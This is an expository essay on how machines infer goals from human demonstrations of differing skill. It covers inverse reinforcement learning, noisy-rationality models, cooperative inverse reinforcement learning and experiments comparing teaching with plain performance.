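# Learning goals from demonstrators of differing skill

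## How machines learn goals from demonstrations

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in which a machine, the learner, learns a task by observing a person, the demonstrator, do it. A demonstration can be a taxi driver's route through a city or the path along which a nursery worker drags a robot arm. Engineers use these methods when they want a machine to do something well but cannot write down what "well" means. Abbeel and Ng (2004) started with the example of highway driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and the safety of pedestrians. Although both researchers were competent drivers, they doubted that they could state this trade-off as a formula, which is harder than demonstrating it. They used the term "apprenticeship learning" to mean that the learner watches someone do the task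 and then does it without that person.

Learning from many people's behaviour is now common in at least two fields, robotics and language models. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread adoption of imitation learning for grasping and moving objects. The hardware it lists includes a portable gripper with a camera interface, built for collecting demonstrations in quantity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the later stages of language model training as a version of the same problem. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers build the scoring rule from human data, which for conversational systems means people's comparisons between answers. Although these comparisons are not strictly demonstrations, they raise the same question of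 how far to trust the people who gave them.

### Copying actions, or inferring a reward

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning, the basic form of copying, splits a demonstration into pairs of situation and action, then fits a rule, called a policy, that predicts the action from the situation. It needs no model of the world or of the demonstrator's reasons. Its weakness is that errors accumulate. For example, a cloned driving policy might drift slightly towards the kerb, into a position the demonstrator was never in. It has no example of how to get back, so it drifts further. Sun and van der Schaar give the standard bound. If the policy errs at rate ε in situations like those in the demonstrations, its mistakes over a task of T steps can grow with T² × ε. In the worst case, a task ten times as long brings a hundred times as many mistakes.

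The other approach is to infer the person's purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a demonstrator's behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the demonstrator values them. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward.) The learner can then use the inferred function to compute its own behaviour, and recompute it when the traffic changes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first machine-learning algorithms for this in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for reward functions that would make it so. Too many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred a reward function under which the observed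 behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

Abbeel and Ng found a way to live with the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer lists beforehand, such as whether the car is touching another car and which lane it is in. The weights are unknown. Any way of driving then has feature counts, meaning the total of each feature over the drive, with later moments counting for less. Its value is the weights times the counts. Two ways of driving with the same counts therefore have the same value whatever the weights are, and a learner that matches the demonstrator's counts can do without the true weights. The algorithm works in a loop:

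1. Count the features in the demonstrations, and in some arbitrary starting policy.
2. Look for weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far, by as wide a margin as possible.
3. Compute the policy that does best under those weights, count its features and add it to the list.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no weights give the demonstrator a margin above a small number ε.

At that point, some mixture of the policies on the list has counts within ε of the demonstrator's, so its value is also within ε of the demonstrator's under any weights of bounded size, including the true ones. The weights from the last round may still be a poor description of what the demonstrator wants.

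In simulated grid worlds, this method needed far fewer demonstrations than copying did to approach the demonstrator's performance, though the demonstrator was a program that acted optimally. For driving, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. One style gave top priority to avoiding collisions, and another aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The learner reproduced both, with a weight on collisions of −0.08 after the careful drive and +0.23 after the other. The algorithm worked as designed, but that design is a concern for anyone who wants to use it with beginners. A beginner who tries to avoid other cars may still keep clipping them, and a learner that matches the beginner's collision count will hit cars too.

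In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano concluded that feature matching in general is still imitation, and that it will never outperform the demonstrator and will reproduce every quirk the features capture. He is right about the mixture of policies that matches the feature counts. But Abbeel and Ng also let the designer look through the list and pick a policy by hand, as they did in the driving experiments. A policy picked this way may beat the demonstrator, but the choice relies on the designer's knowledge of good driving.

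### Allowing for mistakes

A learner that is to do better than its demonstrator needs some account of how a person's goals produce behaviour, mistakes included. This account is the demonstrator model. The strictest one assumes an expert demonstration, which is whatever behaviour earns the most reward while the demonstration lasts, ignoring its effect on the learner's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify it as the key assumption of inverse reinforcement learning. The usual relaxation is a noisy-choice model, which the literature calls Boltzmann rationality:

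P(behaviour | goal) ∝ exp(β × reward of that behaviour under that goal)

The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At zero the person chooses at random, and at infinity the person always takes the best option. In between, the better an option is, the more likely the person is to choose it. *LESS is More* (2020) lists uses of the model in mobile robots, autonomous cars and robot arms. For any β above zero, the best behaviour is still the most probable one, which is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such a demonstrator "noisily expert" and count the model as a variant of the expert assumption.

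*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combined the formula with Bayes' rule. The learner begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward function. It multiplies each prior by the probability that the formula gives to the observed choices under that reward function, then rescales the results to sum to one. The learner needs no tie-break, because it keeps a probability for every goal that fits. Ramachandran and Amir write α where later authors write β, and describe it as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose good actions. Their method uses a fixed α and does not infer it from the demonstrations.

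They applied the formula to single actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to whole routes. If there are three equally good routes and two of them share their first stretch, the whole-route model gives each a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives one half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others, so it would treat a driver's habit of taking the shared road as a sign of preference. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On held-out trips, its most probable route matched the driver's for 79% of the distance, against 72% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest road. They fitted one reward function to all 25 drivers, so a driver who went the long way round by mistake would have pushed the weights in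 the same direction as one who liked the long way.

A small example shows how much the learner's conclusion depends on β. A person chooses between options A and B and values one of them 1 more than the other. The learner starts with even odds on which one the person prefers. Under the formula, a person picks the preferred option with probability 1/(1 + e^−β), which is 0.73 when β is 1 and 0.993 when β is 5. Because the learner started with even odds, after seeing one choice it assigns this same probability to the chosen option being the preferred one. If a novice who prefers A presses B by accident, the learner becomes 73% confident of the wrong goal when β is 1 and 99.3% confident when β is 5.

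Further choices help, but not as quickly as one might hope. Each choice moves the log of the odds up or down by β, so one correct choice cancels one slip at either setting. But suppose the novice behaves as if β were 1, and so slips 27% of the time. In three choices, slips will outnumber correct choices about 18% of the time, leaving a learner that assumes a β of 5 at least 99.3% sure of the wrong goal. Both settings favor the same option throughout this example, but the wrong β gives the learner the wrong level of confidence in it.

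### Two ways of being a novice

A single β also doesn't distinguish task skill from teaching experience, though people use "novice" and "experienced" to describe both. Task skill is how well a person can do the task with the controls provided, so an excellent surgeon may have little of it when using a joystick. Teaching experience is how well a person knows what the learner will infer from a demonstration.

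*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) uses the example of a robot arm that learns to pick unhealthy plants out of a tray. The people demonstrating this task in a nursery could have task skill, teaching experience, both, or neither. A grower who has guided the arm by hand for several seasons has both, so she moves it cleanly and takes plants from every part of the tray. Her colleague handles the arm just as well but has never taught it, and he demonstrates ten perfect picks from the nearest corner. The engineer who installed the arm knows that it needs examples from all over the tray, but he drops half the plants. A temporary worker on his first morning also drops plants, and he takes all of them from the nearest corner.

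Sena and Howard observed that earlier research had mostly judged demonstrators on their physical performance. They list three faults in poor teaching: situations the person never shows, ambiguous demonstrations, and failed attempts. Only the failed attempts are plainly a matter of task skill, since someone who performs the task well can still commit the other two faults. In two experiments, with 30 and 36 participants, feedback based on this analysis raised novices' teaching efficiency by roughly 169 to 180% over unguided teaching.

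People who can do a task well do not always teach it in the best way. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) cites an experiment in which people taught a robot to tell whether an object fits in the hand. Nearly any adult can judge this, but none of the teachers used the provably best strategy for teaching it.

Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, tried to train the teaching side directly, in two experiments with 32 people each, none of them with a professional background in robotics. In the simulated version, participants drew arrows to show what force a two-jointed arm should apply at a series of positions. One group then saw the ideal arrow beside their own. Over eight rounds that group's error, measured as the distance between the controller that the robot learned and the intended one, fell by about 69%,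 while the control group's stayed flat. Across the study, trained participants also taught a motor skill that they had not practised about 64% better. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, report similar gains with a different learning method, 89% on the practised skill and 70% on unpractised ones. The 2024 result is weaker evidence for a separate teaching ability than its title suggests. Software chose the positions, so participants never had to decide what to show, and what they practised was supplying accurate forces, which is close to task skill. (Someone with real teaching experience may go further and give an instructive demonstration, departing from the best behaviour on purpose for what it tells the learner.)

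### Regret, and what "robust" can mean

Regret is the reward lost because the learner acted on its inferred goal instead of the true one. In the example above, a learner that hands B to a person who prefers A incurs a regret of 1. Ramachandran and Amir call this policy loss. They proved that a learner can minimise its expected loss by averaging the candidate reward functions, weighted by probability, and acting on the average. The learner calculates that expectation from its own beliefs, so the expectation's accuracy depends on the β used to form them.

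Suppose the learner could check with the person before acting, for a penalty of 0.1. After the novice's slip, a learner with β = 1 calculates an expected regret of 0.27 from acting immediately, so it should check. A learner with β = 5 calculates an expected regret of 0.007, so it acts without checking and gives the novice the wrong thing.

Claims that a method is "robust to demonstrators" can mean several things, including low average regret across all users and low regret for the user the system serves worst. These goals can conflict. Suppose a system has 90 experienced users and 10 novices. One design gives each experienced user a regret of 0.1 and each novice a regret of 2, for an average of 0.29. Another gives every user a regret of 0.4. The first design has the lower average, but its novices have five times as much regret as they would under the second.

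The remaining sense is a guarantee of low regret for every behaviour in a stated class, such as every demonstrator who makes a mistake on at most one choice in four. This guarantee requires no statistics about who the users are, but it does not cover anyone outside the class. Abbeel and Ng's theorem has a similar form, but its class consists of goals, namely all reward functions that are weighted sums of the listed features. It compares the learner's performance with the demonstrator's rather than with the best possible, so it allows regret as large as the demonstrator's own shortfall, plus ε.

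## Why experienced users may not show the best behaviour

A demonstrator can depart from the best behaviour by accident, like the novice who pressed B, but someone who knows how the learner works may also do it on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that we should expect this, and their first example was making coffee. A person who makes a cup efficiently while a robot watches is teaching it badly, because the robot doesn't learn where the spare coffee is or what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hotplate too long. A good teacher would show it both, even though neither helps make that cup.

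### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the problem as a game between a human and a robot, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The game has a set of possible situations, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how those actions change the situation, and a reward function with a parameter, θ, that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each of its possible values. Both players see everything else, including each other's actions.

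The human and the robot also receive the same reward, which depends on the human's θ. A robot that learns that its owner likes coffee in the morning is therefore rewarded when the owner gets coffee, not when the robot does. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so the designer doesn't have to add teaching or learning as a separate goal.

Apprenticeship learning is a version of this game with two phases. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting, and the robot can observe the human's choices. The human gives an expert demonstration by taking the largest immediate reward on her turn. In the deployment phase, the robot acts alone.

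Theorem 2 of the paper shows that, in the deployment phase, the robot does best by acting as though θ were equal to its mean estimate. It will get no further evidence, so it has nothing to gain from experimenting. If the reward is linear in θ, the expected reward of an action is the reward it would earn if θ equalled that mean. The theorem applies Ramachandran and Amir's result about averaging reward functions to this second phase of the game.

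A player's best response is the policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other player. If the human always gives expert demonstrations, the robot's best response is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, followed by acting on the mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in Theorem 3 that, in some games, the human's best response to this robot is not an expert demonstration. In those games, the human can earn more by departing from expert behaviour when the robot is built to assume it.

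### Paperclips and staples

The proof is an example about office supplies. The human takes one turn, then the robot takes one. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot is far more productive and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The parameter θ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on paperclips:

reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

At first the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely. An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 the three options are worth the same, and the proof has the expert make one of each. A robot that assumes an expert will respond like this:

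| The human makes | The robot infers that θ is | Mean of θ | The robot makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | below 0.5 | 0.25 | 90 staples |
| 1 of each | exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 of each |
| 2 paperclips | above 0.5 | 0.75 | 90 paperclips |

If the robot has seen the human make two staples, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, 50 staples and 50 paperclips are together worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5. If it has seen one of each, 90 of either item are worth only 45, so making 50 of each is best. These inferences depend on how the robot assumes the human chooses what to demonstrate. If it knew that the human made two staples only when θ was below one third, its mean estimate of θ after seeing two staples would be one sixth.

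Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. If she gives an expert demonstration, her two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her items are worth 1 and the robot's 50 of each are worth 50, for a total of 51. By making one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

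Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51 whatever θ is. The two options are worth the same when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, which is the lower point at which she should switch. By symmetry, the upper switching point is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these points, she should make one of each.

The robot has no reason to change its policy in response. The mean is now about 0.22 after two staples and still 0.5 after one of each, so the best batches are the same as before. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such a pair of policies, each a best response to the other, a pedagogic equilibrium.

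The human in this example cares only about which batch the robot will make and the value of her own two items, not about giving the robot the most accurate estimate of θ. If θ were 0.4, making one of each would move the robot's estimate to 0.5, which is closer to the truth than the 0.25 it would reach if she made two staples. She should still make two staples, because 92 × 0.6 = 55.2, which is more than the 51 she would get from making one of each. A robot that knew θ would make the mixed batch for any value between 0.444 and 0.556. The range in which she should make one of each is slightly narrower because her own two items also count.

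In this game, teaching improves on an expert demonstration only slightly on average. It helps for 11% of the possible values of θ, and the gain never exceeds 5. Averaged over all values, an expert and her robot earn a total of 69, and teaching raises this to about 69.27. In other games, she has no reason to teach. For example, if the robot couldn't make mixed batches, it could learn everything it needed from seeing her make two staples or two paperclips, and an expert demonstration would be a best response.

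### Teaching a simulated robot to navigate

The gain can be much larger when the human has more to convey. Working out her exact best response is impractical in bigger tasks, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximation for rewards that are weighted sums of features. A robot that matches feature counts will reproduce the counts it observes. The demonstrator therefore calculates the counts that the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true θ. She then looks for a single path that comes close to them without giving up too much reward:

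choose the path with the highest value of: reward of the path − η × (distance from the target counts)²

A larger η puts more weight on informing the robot.

They tested this on a grid map. Each feature measured closeness to a known point, and θ gave each point a weight between −1 and 1. A simulated human started in the middle of the map and steered for half the available time. Then the robot, which used Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method, started from a random place and acted alone. In their illustrated example, the expert demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas of high reward, so the robot also learns about the second area, which is useful if it starts nearby.

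The researchers drew 500 random settings of θ for a map with three features and for one with ten, and ran both kinds of demonstrator on each. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis. Lower numbers are better on every line:

| | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence between the behaviour that the inferred and true rewards predict | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
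| Distance between the inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures. With ten features, they cut regret by 73% but brought the inferred rewards only 13% closer to the true ones. The robot still had most of the rewards wrong, but it had become much better at choosing where to go.

In a follow-up, the researchers varied β, the noisy-choice model's parameter for how reliably the robot expects the human to choose the better path. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. When β is close to zero, the robot treats the path as random and learns nothing from it. When β is very high, the robot expects only the single best path, and many values of θ share the same best path, so the human cannot signal which value is hers. Section 1 presented β as an allowance for mistakes, but the allowance helped here even though the simulated human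 made none, because it let the robot learn about θ from her detours.

Both demonstrators were programs, and the instructive one used a model of how the robot would draw inferences. None of the three measures includes the reward that the instructive demonstrator gave up while demonstrating. The results therefore indicate how much the robot could gain from a very good teacher, but not how close people come to teaching that well.

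### From a theorem to a prediction about users

In Remark 3, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from the theorem that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that help the system learn fast, even where other behaviour would earn more reward. They add that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing software bugs, and cite a report on the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. If they are right, the users who deliberately depart from the expert assumption will be the experienced ones, whose demonstrations a designer would probably trust most.

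The theorem alone doesn't get us this far. It establishes that some games reward teaching, and its players can settle on their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy. For real users to behave as Remark 3 predicts, each of them has to meet four conditions. The user

- cares enough about how the learner performs later,
- knows, at least roughly, how the learner draws its conclusions,
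- can find a demonstration that is more informative than the best behaviour, and
- pays little for giving it.

In the game, the shared reward satisfies the first condition, but a workplace may not. The temporary worker in the nursery will have left before the arm starts picking, so careful teaching requires effort from him and benefits someone else. The amount at stake also matters. If the robot in the office example could make only 1.8 items of one kind or 1 of each, instead of 90 or 50, the human would have a reason to teach for about 5% of the values of θ, down from 11%.

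### What people do when someone asks them to teach

*Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence that people can teach in this way. The researchers asked one group of online workers to do a task and another to show a partner how it works. In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Someone heading for a goal up and to the right could go right first or up first. Going right first initially looks like heading for the goal in the lower right corner, so going up first is more informative. For the two goals that the researchers scored, the showing group entered from the more informative side an average of 1.82 times per goal, against 1.05 for the doing group. The showing group did this more often even though reaching a goal already reveals which one it is.

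The second experiment is closer to the navigation task. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or took away two points per step. The researchers told all 58 participants which colours were safe. They also told the showing group that another person would watch them and then have to cross a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards the participants' own bonuses. The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group took detours to cross several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and went back and forth over the boundary between two safe colours. On average, participants in the showing group returned to an already visited tile 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the doing group.

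A sceptic might put these detours down to carelessness. Ho and colleagues checked this by fitting two models to the paths: a noisy planner that tries only to do the task, and a teacher that chooses paths for what an observer would infer from them. The teaching model fitted the showing group better, even when the researchers let the planner behave more randomly. They also fed the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats every path as an attempt to do the task. It recovered the true rewards better from the showing group. (A learner that misjudges whether someone is teaching it can also go wrong, but here it gained.)

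These participants met most of the conditions because the experiment supplied them. The bonus gave them a reason to care. They had also just played eight rounds in which they learned which colours were safe and then applied this to a new grid, so they knew the kind of problem their partner would face. Detours over safe tiles lost them no points, and the two groups earned the same total.

*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 80 people in which players lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. The jumpers were strong on some rounds, working three times in four, and weak on others, working one time in four. The showing group had to convey which kind they were, and won or lost 50 points depending on their partner's answer. This group made 0.71 more jumps per round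 than the doing group, and their odds of making a risky jump, one that might end on a red tile, were about 2.7 times as high. Trying to jump a red tile makes sense only for someone who believes the jumpers are strong, so the attempt is informative even when it fails. When new observers watched the recordings, their odds of identifying the right kind were more than twice as high for the showing group's rounds.

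A strong jumper had a one in four chance of failing to clear a red tile, an expected loss of 2.5 points. A right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so the jump was worthwhile if it made the partner even three percentage points more likely to answer correctly. People will evidently accept a loss in order to teach when they can see that the gain is much larger.

*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the coloured-tile demonstrations also help human observers. The odds of judging a colour correctly were 1.5 times as high after a showing demonstration, which would turn 80% correct into about 86%. Both this study and the coloured-tile part of *Communication in Action* reuse the paths of the original 58 people, so they add new observers and analyses but do not test again whether people teach.

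An experiment in *Show or Tell?* (2020) suggests otherwise. In a cooperative game, some people taught a partner by playing and others by chatting. Most of those who taught by playing just tried to get the highest score. Their totals did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone, and in the rounds where they scored less than they could have, the researchers found no clear strategy, such as collecting a single object to convey its value. They may have avoided that strategy partly because it would have lowered their score. But people in the jumper experiment accepted losses, perhaps because their instructions named the one fact to convey and stated what it was worth. Everyday users of a robot seldom get such instructions.

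Remark 3 applies most to learners that will face new situations, as the navigation robot did when it started from a random place. Ho and colleagues point out that if the learner will only ever repeat the same route on the same grid, the best way to show the route is to follow it.

### Finding an informative demonstration

A user who wants to teach must also be able to tell which demonstration would help. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) isolated this ability. Its 80 online participants taught a simulated robot to cross a map by picking only the starting point. Software then drew the best path from there, so nobody could fail for lack of task skill or had to give up reward. The researchers told everyone to choose the most informative paths and offered four dollars to the best teacher.

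In one of the four tasks, the robot had to reach a star, and dark ground used ten times as much battery as light ground. From most starting points, the best route would be the same for many different rates of battery use, so it reveals little about them. The most informative starting point is where a short route over dark ground and a long route over light ground are almost equally good, because the robot's choice there narrows down how much worse dark ground is. Similarly, in the office example, teaching is worthwhile when the human is nearly indifferent between paperclips and staples.

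None of the ten people who taught this task without guidance found an optimal start. Across all four tasks, 5 of 40 taught optimally. Another 40 people read a short explanation that advised them to show every type of terrain and to start where the alternatives are also good. Of these, 17 taught optimally. The groups were separate, so the figures don't track anyone's improvement, but they suggest how much a paragraph of advice can help. The advice also reduced the range of rewards that still fitted the demonstrations, though the test values in the paper's table show a statistically significant reduction only in the battery task. (The paper's text names a different task.) In the battery task, an average of 30% of the possible rewards still fitted after guided teaching, compared with 54% without guidance and 0.06% after the optimal demonstration.

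The explanation roughly describes how the learner draws conclusions, so the experiment bears on two of the conditions for Remark 3. Knowing this made people better at finding informative demonstrations, but 23 of the 40 who knew it still missed the best ones. Some assumed that the longest path would be the most informative, and others started too close to the goal. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, found a similar pattern when people taught a robot a concept. Without instructions, people taught suboptimally in several ways, and they taught much faster when they used the optimal strategy.

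This kind of teaching can also be consistent with the expert assumption. In Cakmak and Lopes' experiment, every path was the best behaviour from its starting point, and the teacher taught only by choosing that point. In their simulations, a learner needed 8 to 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well when the starting points were random rather than optimal. A user who can choose the situation may therefore only ever need to show the best behaviour. Remark 3 is more plausible when the user can't choose, as in the navigation experiment, where every demonstration began in the middle of the map.

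### Whether practice makes teachers

Remark 3 is about experienced users, but hardly any participants in these experiments were experienced. Cakmak and Lopes let each person take part only once. The participants who taught well did so because someone had asked them to show, or had explained what the learner needed. Using a system for a long time is another way to gain the same knowledge, but it may not work as well.

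In the arrow-drawing study by Zhu, Sun and Howard in section 1, the control group practised for eight rounds without seeing the ideal arrows, and did not improve. This suggests that practice alone may not improve performance, though eight rounds is far less practice than a season in the nursery.

Ordinary use gives the user some feedback, because she sees what the machine does next. How much she learns probably depends on the fault. If the grower has only demonstrated picks from the nearest corner, the arm will fail in the far corner the next day, and she can guess why. But she may not notice for weeks that the arm has learned to put slightly too much weight on speed over care, and then she has to work out which of her demonstrations caused this. So I expect practice to teach people to cover more situations well before it teaches them to choose the revealing ones.

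Practice may also have the opposite effect. A user who handles the arm every day becomes quicker and cleaner at the task, and her habits may bring her demonstrations closer to the best behaviour, with fewer detours for the learner's sake. Long use builds task skill but may not build teaching experience, which Remark 3 depends on. A direct test would compare newcomers with long-standing users of the same system, under the same everyday instructions, and count how often each group gives up reward to make a demonstration more informative.

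## Reading a demonstration as performance or as teaching

Some users teach while others just do the task, and a learner usually can't tell which it is watching, so its demonstrator model has to assume one, the other, or some mixture. A literal reading treats a demonstration as an attempt to do the task well, and a pedagogic reading treats it as an attempt to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer for a designer who may be wrong.

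In one example, a robot watches a person walk to a destination. The robot knows that the pavement is always fine to walk on and has to work out whether the grass is too. If the grass is fine, the two routes are equally good, so someone who is only trying to get there takes each route half the time. A teacher always takes the grass, to show that it is fine. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

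Both readers draw the same conclusion from a walk across the grass, but they disagree about a walk on the pavement. If the robot starts with even odds that the grass is fine, a literal reader calculates the new probability as (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3. A pedagogic reader puts it at zero, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were fine.

If a share p of people teach, the correct figure lies between the two. Someone who may walk on the grass now keeps to the pavement with probability (1 − p)/2, and Bayes' rule gives

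P(grass is fine | pavement) = (1 − p) / (3 − p)

This is 1/3 when nobody teaches, 0.2 when half of people do, and still about 0.05 when nine in ten do.

The two errors harm different people. If someone who doesn't mind the grass happens to take the pavement, a robot that reads the demonstration pedagogically will go the long way round from then on. A robot that reads demonstrations literally may cross the lawn even after someone has kept off it on purpose, because it still assigns a one in three probability to the lawn being fine. If Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are right that experienced users are the ones who teach, a pedagogic reading mostly harms newcomers and a literal reading mostly harms experienced users.

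Both errors shrink with more demonstrations. After five walks on the pavement, a literal reader's estimate of the chance that the person doesn't mind the grass is down to 3%. Someone who doesn't mind the grass has a 97% chance of using it at least once in five walks, and seeing that would correct a pedagogic reader as long as its estimate hadn't fallen to zero. The choice of reading therefore matters most when the learner sees only one or two demonstrations.

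### A ranking of the four pairings

Milli and Dragan proved a general result about this choice. It covers any game in which the human and the robot receive the same payoff, whether that payoff is reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. There are two humans and two robots:

- H₀, the literal human, just does the task.
- R₀, the literal robot, is the best response to H₀.
- H₁, the pedagogic human, adapts to R₀ and does at least as well with it as H₀ does.
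- R₁, the pedagogic robot, is the best response to H₁.

If U is the average payoff of a pairing, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ can't do better with H₁.
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, by definition.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ can't do better with H₀.

A teacher paired with a literal reader therefore does at least as well as a non-teacher paired with a pedagogic reader. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal reading is more robust to a wrong guess about whether the human is teaching.

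The ranking is correct, but it doesn't quite settle which robot the designer should choose, because the two mismatched pairings differ in the human as well as the robot. She needs to know how much a teacher loses if the robot reads the demonstration literally, and how much a non-teacher loses if the robot reads it pedagogically. The ranking implies that neither loss is negative, but it doesn't show which is larger.

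Putting payoffs on the grass example shows that either loss can be larger. Suppose the robot gains 1 by crossing grass that is fine, loses 0.4 by crossing grass that is off limits, and gets nothing for staying on the pavement. After seeing a pavement walk, a literal reader expects to gain 1/3 − (2/3 × 0.4) = 0.07 by crossing, so it crosses. The average payoffs are:

| | Literal reader | Pedagogic reader |
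|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Non-teacher | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The four numbers are consistent with the ranking. But misreading the teacher loses 0.20 and misreading the non-teacher loses only 0.05, so the pedagogic reader has the higher average when more than a fifth of users teach. If the penalty for crossing forbidden grass is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the two losses are swapped, and the pedagogic reader does better only when more than four fifths of users teach. If the penalty is more than 0.5, a literal reader also stays off the grass after seeing a pavement walk, so the choice of reading makes no difference.

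The proof also rests on two premises. One, used in the first and third lines, is that each robot responds optimally to the human it models. For real users, this holds only if the robot's model of non-teachers is accurate and its starting probabilities match how common each goal is. If people have habits that the literal model leaves out, a pedagogic reader might happen to serve them better.

The other premise is that teaching improves on plain performance when the robot reads demonstrations literally. Milli and Dragan require only that teaching does no harm on average, so their teacher can be clumsy. Real teaching can still fail this test. For example, someone who wants to show that the lawn is off limits might step onto it and hop straight back, and a literal robot would count that as a step on the grass.

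### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the readers on human demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, in which one group did the task and another tried to teach it. (Milli and Dragan give the number of participants as 60, while Ho and colleagues report 58.) The robot started with equal probabilities for the eight possible combinations of safe and penalised colours. After watching a demonstration, it chose the most probable combination, and it was scored on how often that choice was correct.

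The pedagogic reader assumed that a teacher cares about her own points plus a bonus for raising a literal reader's belief in the true reward function. Milli and Dragan took this model's settings from later work by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen the settings that best matched these same demonstrations. That should have given the pedagogic reader an advantage.

The pedagogic reader did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal reader did with people who were teaching, as the ranking predicts. Contrary to the prediction, the literal reader also did slightly better than the pedagogic reader with people who were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that the pedagogic reader had no advantage with participants who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who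 followed the model exactly, the pedagogic reader did better than the literal reader, so the problem lies in how real teachers differ from the model.

They hypothesize that people vary in how much they teach. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the participants doing the task, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In a simulation where 70% of teachers taught and the rest just did the task, the pedagogic reader's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal reader's hardly changed.

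They also tried a model in which a person chooses between teaching and plain performance at every step. The single setting that best fitted the whole group was teaching half the time. The pedagogic reader was 97% accurate on simulated people who all had this setting, but only 90% accurate when each simulated person had the setting that best fitted one real participant. So it worked fairly well on people who taught only half the time, but less well on a population in which some people teach most of the time and others hardly at all.

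Milli and Dragan accept that this is only part of the explanation. A fall of ten percentage points would still leave the pedagogic reader ahead of the literal one, so people must also depart from the teaching model in ways that nobody has identified. They think the best reason to choose the literal reader is that it is robust to these unknown departures. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from one grid task and about thirty teachers.

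### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic reader a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses about the tiles. The model they gave it mixes teaching and plain performance, and it predicted the participants' moves far better than either pure model.

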